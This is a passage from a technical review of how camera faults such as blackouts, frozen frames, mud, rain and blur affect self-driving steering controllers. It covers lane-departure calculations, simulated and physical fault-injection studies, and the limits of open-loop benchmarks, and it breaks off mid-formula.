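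| Situation, with a margin of 0.75 m | Δκ (per metre) | Distance | Time at 20 km/h | Time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, steering held at a 500 m radius | 0.002 | 27.4 m | 4.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Bend of 200 m radius, wheels straight | 0.005 | 17.3 m | 3.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Bend of 50 m radius, wheels straight | 0.02 | 8.7 m | 1.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Bend of 50 m radius, steering held for an equal bend the other way | 0.04 | 6.1 m | 1.1 s | 0.4 s |

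Whether a blackout or a freeze is worse depends on the road ahead. A right-angled bend with a 50-metre radius is about 79 metres long. If the fault starts halfway round and c is zero, a blackout takes the car out of its lane after 8.7 metres. A freeze with a perfect last command holds the turn for the remaining 39 metres, and the car leaves its lane 8.7 metres after the bend ends. If the last command is 5 per cent too weak, Δκ is 0.001 and the car leaves its lane after 39 metres, just as the bend is ending. In an S-bend, a freeze is worse than a blackout with straight wheels, because it keeps turning the car the wrong way once the road curves the other way.

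The approximations behind these figures vary in importance:

- The small-angle step hardly matters. For the 50-metre bend, exact geometry gives 8.69 metres instead of 8.66.
- A car rarely points exactly along its lane. If it already points one degree towards the outside of the bend, 8.7 metres becomes 7.8. Even on a straight road with the wheels perfectly straight, one degree takes the car out of its lane after 43 metres.
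- The equations track the rear axle, and the front wheels are nearly three metres further on. If the car is already in the bend when its wheels straighten, a front wheel crosses the line after only about 6 metres.
- Real wheels take time to turn to a new angle, which lengthens the distance after a blackout. In a freeze, the wheels are already at the angle they will hold.

Tyre slip also limits where the bicycle model applies. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) describes a comparison of this model with a much more detailed vehicle model on curves at various speeds. The simple model held up as long as the sideways acceleration stayed below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A bend with a 50-metre radius requires 3.9 m/s² at 50 km/h. The limit is 4.9 m/s² on dry asphalt, with μ around 1,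 but 3.4 m/s² on a wet road, with μ around 0.7, so the bend exceeds it in the wet. This matters when a frozen command holds the car in the bend, but much less when the wheels are straight, because the tyres then carry almost no sideways force.

A controller with memory gets a little further. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers, its state, from each image to the next. A toy version has a single number h as its state and steers by it:

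hₜ = 0.95 hₜ₋₁ + 0.05 uₜ,

where u is the steering computed from the current image alone. When a blackout begins, u drops to c, and the old steering fades by 5 per cent with each frame. At 30 images a second, it halves about every 0.45 seconds. If c is zero, a car at 50 km/h in the 50-metre bend now leaves its lane after about 1.0 second instead of 0.6. Trained recurrent networks are more complicated, and their state may last much longer or change abruptly. Still, the state comes only from past images, so it may carry the car round the rest of a bend but contains no direct evidence of where the car has drifted since.

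### When mud covers part of the view

Mud on part of the lens leaves some of the feedback working. As the car drifts, the visible parts of the road still move across the image, and the network can respond to them. If the mud adds a constant steering error b, and the network steers back with a curvature of k for each metre the car is off centre, the car settles where the two cancel, at an offset of b/k.

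The two-second correction described earlier implies a k of about 0.005. An error of b = 0.002 would leave the car about 40 centimetres off centre, still inside its lane. The same error during a blackout takes the car out of its lane after 27 metres. Once b exceeds about 0.004, the offset is more than 75 centimetres and the car leaves its lane even though the feedback works. This calculation ignores weaving and treats k as fixed, though mud over the lane markings would probably reduce it.

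The effect of mud therefore depends on which part of the image it covers. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* describes an experiment on PilotNet, as NVIDIA later called its steering network. The researchers marked the regions of an image that most influenced the steering, widened them by 30 pixels, and shifted only those regions sideways. This changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. The evidence is indirect because the researchers moved pixels rather than covering them, but it suggests that a patch of mud over the sky would do little harm, while an equal patch over the lane markings could remove most of the information the network uses to steer.

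Mud can also add false cues. Convolutional layers respond strongly to the outline of a dark blob, and if that outline slants across the lower half of the image, it may resemble the edge of a road. When the car turns, a real road edge moves in the image, so the controller stops correcting once the car is back in place. The outline of the mud stays in the same place in the image however far the car turns, so the steering error continues.

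### Seventeen camera faults in a simulated town

Ceccarelli and Secci's experiments in CARLA allow a rough check of this account. They list 26 ways a camera can fail, including rain, ice, and bright lines across the image after laser light from a LiDAR has damaged the sensor. For the driving tests, they left out failures that produce no image and those with no single typical effect, and chose 17 settings from the rest.

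The agent was Learning by Cheating (2019). Ten times per simulated second, it planned five waypoints from a 384 × 160 pixel image, and a separate low-level controller followed them. The agent drove among 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians in Town02, a small CARLA town whose junctions are all T-junctions. Each task was a straight road, a route with one turn, or a longer route with several turns. The weather was a clear noon, a wet and cloudy noon, or hard rain at sunset.

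Each setting had 150 runs, 50 per task, and there were also 150 fault-free golden runs, split the same way. The total was 18 × 150 = 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination within the time the trip would take at an average of 10 km/h. It ended in failure at the first collision or when time ran out.

| Fault | Result over 150 runs |
|---|---|
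| None | 4 collisions, all on the longer routes |
| One dead pixel in a corner | 5 collisions |
| Banding (lines across the image) | 6 collisions |
| 200 dead pixels; a black vertical line down the middle | Well tolerated |
| Dirt; ice; rain | Variable, with the most collisions on the longer routes and the fewest on straight roads |
| Black image; strong blur; heavy noise; condensation; broken lens | The worst results |

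The black-image result fits the constant-output account well, because the agent's successes on straight roads with a black image suggest that the path it planned was close to straight. With less severe faults, most collisions happened during a turn, while the agent could usually still avoid a vehicle directly in front. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute this to the damaged image being too poor for planning a path but good enough for detecting a large object nearby. Another explanation is that an agent that steers too little in a turn leaves its lane within a few metres. Both explanations could be true, and collision counts cannot distinguish between them.

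Dead pixels probably did less harm than blur because they left more information about the road. Two hundred dead pixels are 0.3 per cent of the image, and the lane edges remain sharp between them. The blur replaced each pixel with the average of a 12 × 12 block, which blends a distant lane marking into the road around it. Training may also have helped with dead pixels, because the agent's developers had randomly deleted pixels from its training images. But they had also added blur and noise, and both were still among the worst faults, so training on a type of fault evidently does not protect a network from a severe form of it.

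The 2,700 runs are a selection from a larger campaign of 4,800 runs with 31 settings, which Secci and Ceccarelli first described in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020). In that campaign, faults with the same label could have very different effects. One of the two pictures of ice laid over the image was among the worst faults overall. The other led to 25 collisions in 150 runs, with 3 in the 51 sunny runs and 22 in the 99 runs with clouds or rain. Strong brightening did far more harm in sunshine, when the images were already bright, than in clouds or rain. The study used only one or two pictures for each kind of dirt, ice or water, so it cannot establish that ice is generally worse than dirt.

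With ten black lines across the image, five horizontal and five vertical, the agent had no collisions on the single-turn routes and one on the straight roads. Added edges therefore do not always mislead a network. Horizontal and vertical lines may look too different from the slanting edges of a road for the network to confuse them.

In the same study, Ceccarelli and Secci tested six object detectors on recorded street images, and the results are a reason not to judge a driving agent by perception tests. When they removed all colour, four of the detectors scored below 10 per cent and a fifth stopped working. For the driving agent, grey images were among the five least harmful settings in both cloudy and rainy weather, with two collisions in each. This may be because the agent, unlike the detectors, had been trained on images with altered colours. By contrast, most detectors tolerated most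 scratches, but a broken lens was among the worst faults for the driving agent.

The study is a limited test of lane departure because it counted collisions, so a car that left its lane without hitting anything did not count. The faults also began with the first image, so no car lost its view after it was well placed on the road, and the results include nothing comparable to the distances in the table of departure times. AVFI's measure of the time from fault to violation would have helped.

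Some runs timed out, typically after the agent braked hard for another vehicle and never started moving again. The constant-output account may explain part of this too. While the car is stationary and the image is black, the controller receives the same image and a speed of zero at every step, so if its output for those inputs keeps the car stopped, the car will stay stopped indefinitely.

### Mud, rain and missing images in openpilot

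In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested a system with a very different structure, version 0.4.2 of Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance program openpilot. It steered certain Honda, Acura and Toyota models within their lanes with the help of a phone camera, and used mainly radar to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

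Only a small part of the tested system was learned. In the real openpilot, a neural network found the lane markers and estimated the path, and hand-written code turned that path into steering torque. Comma.ai had not published its vision software, so Rubaiyat's group wrote a substitute. A neural network with one hidden layer of ten units identified the image patches that contained a lane marker. Conventional programs then extracted the edges in those patches and grouped them into a left and a right line. The results therefore apply to a simple lane finder connected to openpilot's control code, not to an end-to-end controller or Comma.ai's own network.

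The images came from recorded road video. The software shifted each image horizontally to match the simulated car's sideways movement, so steering affected the images that followed. The car started at 60 miles an hour (97 km/h) behind another vehicle, which drove more slowly, sped up, slowed down or stopped, depending on the scenario. The simulator checked for three hazards: getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping completely with nothing in front, and leaving the lane. Treating a needless stop as a hazard makes sense because traffic behind may run into the car. Secci and Ceccarelli, by contrast, classed their timeouts as safe failures.

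The fault began when conditions were already risky in 5,640 experiments, for example when the car was close to the vehicle ahead and still gaining on it, and at a random time in another 5,640. Both sets included many experiments with radar and speed-sensor faults. For lens occlusion, the injector added dark, blurred circles with radii of 5 to 50 pixels at random positions in the image, to imitate mud or snow stuck to the camera. A separate snow fault imitated falling flakes.

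| Camera fault | Hazards when started in risky conditions | Hazards when started at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 130 of 140 (93%) | 135 of 200 (68%) |
| Loss of camera data | 12 of 18 (67%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Changed contrast | 78 of 139 (56%) | 87 of 200 (44%) |
| Lens occlusion | 72 of 140 (51%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| Falling snow | 57 of 140 (41%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| Fog, brightness or blur | 0 of 405 | 3 of 580 |

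The results for fog (0 per cent) and snow (41 per cent) are good evidence that added edges can mislead a lane finder. The group made the snow images by applying the fog effect and then scattering small white blocks over the picture. Fog alone did no harm, so the white blocks probably did. Rain, the most dangerous fault, consisted largely of thin bright streaks, which an edge-based program can easily confuse with lane markers. Softening existing edges made almost no difference.

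That is nearly the reverse of the CARLA results, where blur was among the worst faults and a grid of black lines did little. Some of the difference arises because the faults differed in strength. The strongest averaging blur in the openpilot tests covered 6 × 6 pixels, half the width of the one in CARLA. The rest probably comes from the vision software. A program that explicitly detects edges can tolerate a faint edge but not a false one, whereas the trained CARLA network may rely on fine detail that blur destroys. The severity of a partial occlusion therefore depends on which cues the system uses, even when the mask is identical.

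When the group corrupted the lane positions that the vision stage produced, 539 of 540 faults that started in risky conditions led to a hazard. The steering code followed the wrong path, so this version evidently lacked an effective check between vision and steering.

Losing the camera data altogether had a different effect from a blackout in an end-to-end network. openpilot detected that the data had stopped, showed an alert, and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first. No simulated driver took over, and a hazard followed in 12 of 18 cases, a small sample. The car was still in danger even though the software had correctly detected the fault, because its only planned response was to hand control to a person.

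With mud, rain or snow in the image, the alerts were mostly for steering saturation, meaning that the system demanded more steering torque than its limit. They were triggered by the bad image's effect on the steering and did not identify the camera as the cause. Across all the faults that started in risky conditions, including radar faults, 402 of 1,316 hazards came without any alert. When an alert did come first, it preceded the hazard by an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compared this with an average driver reaction time of 1.8 seconds and concluded that drivers would generally have time to respond. That may be true on the roads they simulated, but in a 50-metre bend at 50 km/h, a car whose wheels go straight leaves its lane after 0.6 seconds, so even an alert at the first black image would come too late for an average driver.

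## What happened when camera faults were tested on physical cars?

Physical tests are rarer than experiments like those with CARLA and openpilot, which drove no real car off a road. Most physical tests use small cars, which can crash without hurting anyone. The largest test fed disturbed images to a full-size Volkswagen.

### Colour and depth on a roboracer

The roboracer study *Depth Matters* tested whether an end-to-end controller steers better with both colour and depth images than with colour alone. *Multimodal RGB-D Autonomous Agents Steered by Deep Neural Networks* (Clement, 2025) covers the same experiments in more detail.

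One camera unit on the 1:10-scale car produced 30 colour images and 30 depth images a second. In a depth image, each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. An experienced driver steered the car with a wheel and pedals while watching the colour images on a monitor, so mud on the lens would have blocked his view too. He drove in both directions on five indoor tracks walled with pipes, at no more than 0.9 metres a second. This produced about 100,000 pairs of images and steering angles.

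Clement's group built 20 controllers by combining five ways of processing the images with four kinds of recurrent network. One of the five used colour alone. Another, early fusion, added depth as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. A third, late fusion, processed colour and depth in separate networks and joined the results. The other two used depth to shift the points at which a convolutional layer samples the colour image. All the recurrent networks worked on sequences of 16 frames, or about half a second of driving.

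In the open-loop test, late fusion with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network) had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0059, compared with 0.0075 for early fusion with an LSTM and 0.0096 for the best colour-only controller. The group then tested the 14 most promising controllers on the car, on a new 24-metre track. Five of them completed the required five laps in a row without a crash. The late-fusion LSTM failed because it steered right at the exit of a right-hand bend, where the human driver steered left.

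Clement suspects that slow computation caused that crash, but delay can't be the whole explanation, because the late-fusion LSTM took 12.7 milliseconds per image on average and two of the successful controllers took about 21. She also notes that the LSTM's steering seemed to depend more on earlier images than on the current one. That seems a likelier cause, since most images from the last half-second still show the bend when the car is leaving it.

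Even with a clean camera, both colour-only controllers crashed around the second bend. The study is therefore evidence that depth helped these networks drive, but it can't establish that depth helps a controller handle a camera fault.

The group injected one fault, adding Gaussian noise to the colour and depth images of four of the successful controllers while the car was driving. Three of the four crashed at the lowest noise level. The early-fusion LSTM completed its laps at that level and at two higher ones. Its steering differed from the human driver's by 0.032 radians (root mean square) without noise and by 0.037 to 0.042 with it. The difference was largest at the weakest noise, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. The strength of the noise is unclear because the levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are called variances but labelled σ, which usually means standard deviation. If pixel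 values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 32% of the full range, rather than 10%.

The frame drops in this study were unintentional. The car's computer had no hardware for speeding up neural networks, so it lost about 7 of the 30 frames each second. The early-fusion LSTM still completed its five laps, with and without noise. To check whether the losses had affected the steering, Clement later ran the network on every recorded frame and compared how much the steering changed from one prediction to the next. The two distributions were very similar.

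That comparison is an open-loop test on a drive that had already gone well, and a distribution of steering changes does not show where on the track they happened. The lengths of the gaps also matter. The car moved 6 centimetres between good images if the seven lost frames were scattered singly, but 24 centimetres if they came in a row, on a track with about half a metre on each side. *Depth Matters* concludes that the controller is highly resilient to "unpredictable data loss". It is safer to conclude only that one controller could still drive slow laps while losing about a quarter of its frames, in whatever pattern this computer lost them.

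The study has no test in which only one of the two kinds of image fails, which is the case where a second sensor should help most. On this car, such a test would have to simulate the failure in software, because one camera unit produces both images and unplugging it would remove both.

### Artificial snow on a small track

Jalal Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, altered the scene instead of the camera image. They used a JetRacer, a small robot car with an NVIDIA computer, on a track built from tatami mats with lane markings. They left out some segments of the lines and added reflective surfaces, zones that block the view, loose artificial snow, and patches of oil that made the surface slippery.

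Their controllers learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward, in CARLA. One of the two main controllers is a pipeline that removes snowflakes from the image, estimates the centre line of the lane, and then steers. The other, AR-CADPG, is end-to-end. During training, a second network tried to make each controller fail, and the car carried out a mixture of the two commands:

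ã = (1 − α)a + αb,

where a is the controller's command, b is its opponent's and α is 0.1. This prepares the controller for a car that does not respond exactly as commanded, such as one on ice. To prepare it for bad images, the group drew snowflakes on the training pictures and randomly removed lane markings.

On 50 random simulated routes with slippery roads, the end-to-end controller had a root-mean-square sideways error of 0.23 metres, compared with 0.27 for the pipeline and 0.42 for the simplest baseline. The group then fine-tuned the controllers on a limited set of real drives and tested them on the tatami track. They report that the end-to-end controller held its path more steadily than the pipeline and recovered better from disturbances.

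No error figures, run counts or crash counts are given for the physical car. The same track had snow, missing lines and oil, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

A more basic problem is that AR-CADPG receives the car's speed, its sideways distance from the lane centre and its heading as well as the camera image. On the real car, a separate tracking camera estimates the car's motion and presumably supplies these three values. A controller that is given its distance from the centre can steer back without any image of the road. The experiment may therefore be weak evidence of how a car would cope if its only source of position were a snow-covered camera.

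### From the simulator to the real room

Neither of these studies drove the same course under matched conditions in a simulator and in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) made this comparison in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a Donkeycar and a simulated copy. They injected no camera faults, but their results bear on how far the simulated fault tests can be trusted.

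Their end-to-end controller, a DAVE-2-style network trained on 50 laps with the real camera, had to stay on the track and steer around obstacles. The group tested it in four ways. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car drove through the real room, but the network received simulated images rendered from the car's measured position. In the third, which they call mixed reality, the network received real images with simulated objects pasted in. In the fourth, everything was real. The table gives the number of failed runs.

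| Course | All simulated | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One obstacle in a bend, one just after | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator predicted failure in the bend, where the real car succeeded every time, and success in the new room, where the real car left the track after 37 per cent of the course. The bend result is much firmer. If simulated and real runs were equally likely to succeed, a split as clean as the bend's five against none would occur by chance about once in 126 comparisons, and the new room's three against none about once in ten.

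The images seem to be the cause. In the bend, the real car failed on simulated images just as the simulated car did, so the simulator's physics was not the cause. On the structural similarity scale, where identical images score 1, simulated images scored 0.21 to 0.23 against real ones, while the mixed images scored 0.81 to 0.93. For a network trained on real photographs, a simulated image acts like a camera fault. In the new room, the problem was an unfamiliar background, which the simulator did not reproduce.

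Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a modular system that used LiDAR. On the harder course, it failed in 4 of 8 real runs and none of 8 simulated ones. When the group gave the system's planner the obstacles' true positions, it succeeded in all 16 real and simulated runs, so the failures came from perception.

These results suggest that tests of some camera faults carry over from a simulator to a real car better than others. An all-black image is the same in both, so a network without memory computes the same steering from it. The car may still respond differently, since the simulated Donkeycar turned left with a radius about 0.8 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres and travelled 30 per cent too far for the same throttle. Tests of mud, blur and noise are harder to transfer because the network's output also depends on the rest of the image. For those faults, a software mask over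 real camera images is probably a better test than a simulator, since it resembles the mixed-reality condition that matched the real outcome on all three courses.

### What does not shrink with the car

A small car can drive a miniature lane and bend, but its camera still takes 20 or 30 images a second. The gap between images matters more the farther the car travels during it, relative to the width of its track.

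| Vehicle | Speed | Images per second | Distance between images | Share of track or lane width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboracer in the depth study | 0.9 m/s | 30 | 3 cm | 3% |
| Donkeycar at its top speed | 1.4 m/s | 21 | 6.7 cm | 13% |
| Full-size car at 20 km/h | 5.6 m/s | 30 | 19 cm | 6% |
| Full-size car at 50 km/h | 13.9 m/s | 30 | 46 cm | 14% |

The last two rows assume a lane 3.3 metres wide. By this measure, the fast Donkeycar is a fair model of town driving. The roboracer had nearly five times as many images per track width travelled as a car at 50 km/h would have, which must have made its lost frames easier to tolerate.

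Delays don't shrink either, and they matter more at higher speeds. Tampuu (2023) studied this with 1:10-scale cars in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*. Imitation training pairs each image with the driver's action at the same moment, but the car responds only after the computer has processed the image and the wheels have turned. A fast car also has to start its turns earlier because of its inertia. Tampuu changes the training labels to allow for the delay instead of trying to remove it.

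Tampuu also warns that researchers may judge a good network to be poor if they test it at "a safe low speed". A network that has learned from fast driving will presumably start its turns too early when the car is driven slowly.

Stopping distance scales in yet another way. A car that brakes with deceleration a from speed v stops after

d = v² / 2a.

With a = 7 m/s², a full-size car at 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop, or about three car lengths. If a one-tenth-scale car drives at a tenth of that speed, the distance it travels between images correctly shrinks to a tenth, but its stopping distance shrinks to a hundredth. That is 14 centimetres, less than a third of the small car's length. To stop in three car lengths, it has to drive at 4.4 metres a second, but then it travels more than three times too far between images, so no single speed scales both distances correctly. A faster camera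 would solve the problem, but it would have to take about 95 images a second, and every other delay would have to shrink by the same factor of 3.2.

This matters for any controller that responds to a fault by stopping, because tests on a small, slow car with good brakes will make stopping look safer than it is. In practice, small cars often have poor brakes, which partly offsets the effect. The Donkeycar in the reality-gap study needed 18 centimetres to stop from about 0.43 metres a second, a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s².

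Crash harm shrinks more than anything else when a car is scaled down. A car built to one tenth in every dimension from the same materials has a thousandth of the mass, and at a tenth of the speed it has a hundred-thousandth of the kinetic energy. Researchers can therefore let it crash as many times as they need for reliable statistics, which nobody can do with a full-size car on a public street.

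### A Volkswagen on a public street

The Passat study by Lambertenghi and colleagues is the closest test to ordinary driving. It used a 450-metre street with two-way traffic, three bends, no junctions and no lane markings. Parked cars stick out into the right-hand lane, so the network had to find the drivable part of the road and steer around the cars.

The car was a plug-in hybrid that drove at a fixed 20 km/h while a DAVE-2-style network steered. The network had learned from about 292,000 pairs of images and steering commands, collected over 150 drives on the same street. As on a roboracer, an injection program ran between the camera and the network. It kept each image's original timestamp.

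The study covers 72 disturbances, 31 for LiDAR and the rest for the camera. The description of the method lists 41 camera disturbances, but the discussion of the results gives the total as 42. The correct number is almost certainly 41, because five severities for each camera disturbance and three for each LiDAR one give 41 × 5 + 31 × 3 = 298, the number of offline tests.

Those 298 offline tests used a 128-second recorded drive. Another 298 tests ran on the car's own computers with recorded data, to check that each disturbance was fast enough for live use. A further 119 tests took place on the street, about 70 of them with camera disturbances, and a separate training trial added 30 drives. Only about a fifth of the more than 740 tests involved driving the car.

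The group left five camera disturbances, including artificial rain and fog, out of the street tests because they took longer to apply than the 33 milliseconds between images. For each of the other 36, the group started at severity 5, the strongest, and lowered the severity one level at a time until the car completed the route. For these tests, the route was a shorter section of the street with two bends.

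The network completed the route at the highest severity, 5, with 21 of the 36 disturbances. It failed at that severity with the other 15, but completed the route with each of them at some lower severity. The table gives ten examples. The offline error is the mean squared difference between the network's steering on disturbed and clean images, averaged over all severities.

| Disturbance | Offline error | Highest severity completed | Failures at higher severities |
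|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 | Erratic start at 2 to 5 |
| Cutout | 1.62 | 2 | Understeer at 3, erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 | Understeer at 3 to 5 |
| Frost | 1.11 | 1 | Oversteer at 2, collision at 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | None |
| Splatter | 0.59 | 3 | Erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 4 | Understeer at 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 | Oversteer at 3 to 5 |
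| Defocus blur | 0.15 | 5 | None |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision at 5 |

Understeer means the car turned too little in a bend and drifted outwards, and oversteer means it turned too sharply. An erratic start means the steering jumped about so much that the run could not get under way. A collision means contact with something stationary, typically a parked car.

Cutout removes patches of the image, so it is the closest of the 41 perturbations to a partly covered lens. At severity 2, the car drove the whole route. At severity 3, it didn't turn far enough in a bend, as one would expect if the network had lost part of its view of the road edge. At severities 4 and 5, it never started driving.

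The erratic starts suggest that the cutout patches, unlike mud on a lens, probably moved from frame to frame. The network has no memory, so the same image always produces the same steering. If the patches had stayed in place, a car that had hardly moved would have received nearly the same image in every frame, and its steering should not have jumped.

The blur results also contrast with those from CARLA, where strong blur and heavy noise were among the worst faults. On the street, the car completed the route at the highest severity with defocus, Gaussian and motion blur, and with three kinds of noise. The settings differ, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The lack of lane markings on the street may also have helped, because a network that steers by large shapes, such as kerbs and parked cars, relies less on the fine detail that blur and noise obscure.

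Apart from the erratic starts, most failures happened in the middle of the route, where oversteer, understeer and collisions formed three neighbouring clusters. In those collisions, the car began to recover from mild understeer but still drifted into the cars parked after the bend. Without the parked cars, the same steering error might have counted as a success.

### A small error and a crash, a large error and no crash

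Offline error and failure on the street had a rank correlation of 0.56, but there were large exceptions. High-pass filtering, which removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps the edges, had an average offline error of only 0.10, yet with the filtering at severity 5, the car hit something after 96 per cent of the route. Raindrops had an average error of 0.80, and 1.88 at their worst severity, but the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops.

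The error of 0.10 is measured in squared radians of steering-wheel angle, so the typical error is √0.10 = 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees. If the front wheels turn by a fifteenth of that angle and the axles are 2.8 metres apart (both assumed values), the path's curvature is wrong by about 0.0075 per metre. By the bicycle-model formula, this error would use up a 0.75-metre margin in 14 metres of driving if it were always in the same direction and never corrected. The small average therefore doesn't rule out a crash, and it doesn't show whether the errors add up or cancel out.

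For raindrops, the same conversion gives a typical error of 51 degrees, enough to leave the lane in about 8 metres. The car completed the run, so it must have corrected itself. Its steering was among the smoothest of all the runs, which fits a steady error limited by feedback, where the car drives to one side of its usual path but stays on the road. The cross-track error of 1.11 metres, one of the largest among the completed runs, seems to confirm this.

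That figure is hard to interpret. When the group later drove the same network along the full street with clean images, its average cross-track error was 1.18 metres. Only two of the 36 disturbances had a higher average in their completed runs. The routes were different, and parked cars moved between test days, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, without an undisturbed baseline on the shorter route, there is little reason to attribute a cross-track error of about a metre to the fault.

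The delay added by the injection does not explain the high-pass crash either, because the filter took 13 milliseconds on average, in which the car moved about 7 centimetres. Chance is a better explanation. The group seem to have driven each setting once and stopped testing a disturbance after a completed run, so a fault that makes the car fail half the time has an even chance of passing at severity 5. A collision near the end of a route may also depend heavily on where other cars were parked that day.

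Part of the mismatch is probably noise of this kind, and part is the effect of feedback, which no offline test includes. More runs would remove only the noise.

The modular system, which drove with LiDAR, had a different weakness. Under impulse noise it kept about 96 per cent of its detections, but the car failed at all three severities. During the drives, the system briefly lost vehicles it had detected and then detected them again. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the planner could not produce a stable path around objects that kept disappearing. A detection rate averaged over a whole recording does not show these gaps, just as an average rate of frame loss does not show bursts of lost frames.

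### Real mud, rain and sun

The group then tried to make the steering network more robust. For each training image, they made one altered copy with a randomly chosen disturbance and severity. This doubled the data, and they fine-tuned the network on the combined set. They then drove the car along the full street in real conditions, three times with the original network and three times with the fine-tuned one. The mud test used real mud on the windscreen, so it provides the most direct evidence here of how a covered view affects a full-size car.

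| Condition | Original network completed | Fine-tuned network completed | Where the original network failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | After 42% and 62% of the route |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Between 43% and 60% |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | After 13%, 14% and 67% |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Between 35% and 61% |

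In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed 1 run of 12 and the fine-tuned network completed all 12. That difference is too large to be chance, and a change in the weather is also an unlikely explanation because the group alternated between the two networks. The fine-tuned network also drove slightly better in normal conditions, with an average cross-track error of 1.02 metres instead of 1.18.

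The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the fine-tuned network had more training as well as altered images, and the trial did not include a third network with the same amount of extra training on clean images. The fine-tuned network also did better in normal conditions, which suggests that some of the gain came from the additional training itself. However, clean images alone are unlikely to have taught it to drive with mud obscuring the camera's view.

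With mud on the windscreen, the original network oversteered twice and hit an obstacle once. Its steering was still smoother than the fine-tuned network's and its own in normal conditions. Artificial cutout produced some of the most unsteady steering of any completed run. The fixed patch of mud seems to have made the steering steadier but wrong. If so, a monitor that checks for jerky steering would detect the cutout but not the mud.

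The raindrop tests are an even clearer warning against relying on artificial faults. The original network completed its route with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The real test was longer and took place on another day, so the difference between artificial and real drops may not fully explain the failures. Even so, the artificial test would have led people to expect this network to cope with rain.

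Training with these imperfect imitations still worked. This fits a suggestion by Lambertenghi and colleagues that varied disturbances can make a network more robust even if they are not physically accurate. An artificial raindrop can poorly predict how a network will drive in the rain and still help in training, because it teaches the network to rely less on any one part of the image.

The study leaves open how far this extends beyond the one street. The training drives took place in autumn and the tests in winter, but both used the same 450 metres. The network may have learned to recognise its position from a few landmarks, such as a gatepost or a roofline, and to steer from a memorised route. Mud would then be much less of a problem than on an unfamiliar road. Tests on a second street would help settle this, as would tests with a second steering network, since the study used only one design.

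The 41 camera disturbances did not include a blackout, a freeze or a run of lost frames. All three would have been easy to add, because the injection program already handled every image. If a car's wheels straighten in a 50-metre bend at 20 km/h, the car takes about 1.6 seconds to leave its lane, so a safety driver who expected the fault would have had time to take the wheel.

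## Does a high benchmark score show that a model uses its cameras?

A model that keeps most of its benchmark score when its camera fails may be robust to the fault, or it may have made little use of the camera. This ambiguity hardly arises for DAVE-2, which steers from the image alone. Newer planners also receive ego status, meaning the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command as numbers. The controller on the artificial-snow track even received its distance from the lane centre. If such inputs are enough for a good score, losing the image lowers the score only slightly, and the small drop reflects the benchmark more than the controller.

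### Good scores on nuScenes without a camera

Many end-to-end planners became known for their results in an open-loop test on nuScenes. The planner predicts the car's positions over the next three seconds, and the test measures the average distance between those positions and the ones the human driver reached.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network that had no camera. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known camera-based planners. The command came from the recording and was "left" if the car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, so it revealed part of the path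 the network had to predict. But without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres.

The past positions also came from a human driver. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) left them out, and their network still had an error of 0.35 metres. They found that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where holding the current speed and direction is usually good enough.

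When VAD received blank images, its perception broke down completely, but its planned path hardly got worse. Planning error alone would therefore have made VAD look very robust to a camera blackout. When the speed input was set to 100 metres a second, the planned paths became absurd.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Two newer benchmarks are harder to pass on ego status alone. In NAVSIM, the planner receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and returns a plan for the next four seconds. The software moves a simulated car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is, in outline,

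score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on drivable area) × (weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort),

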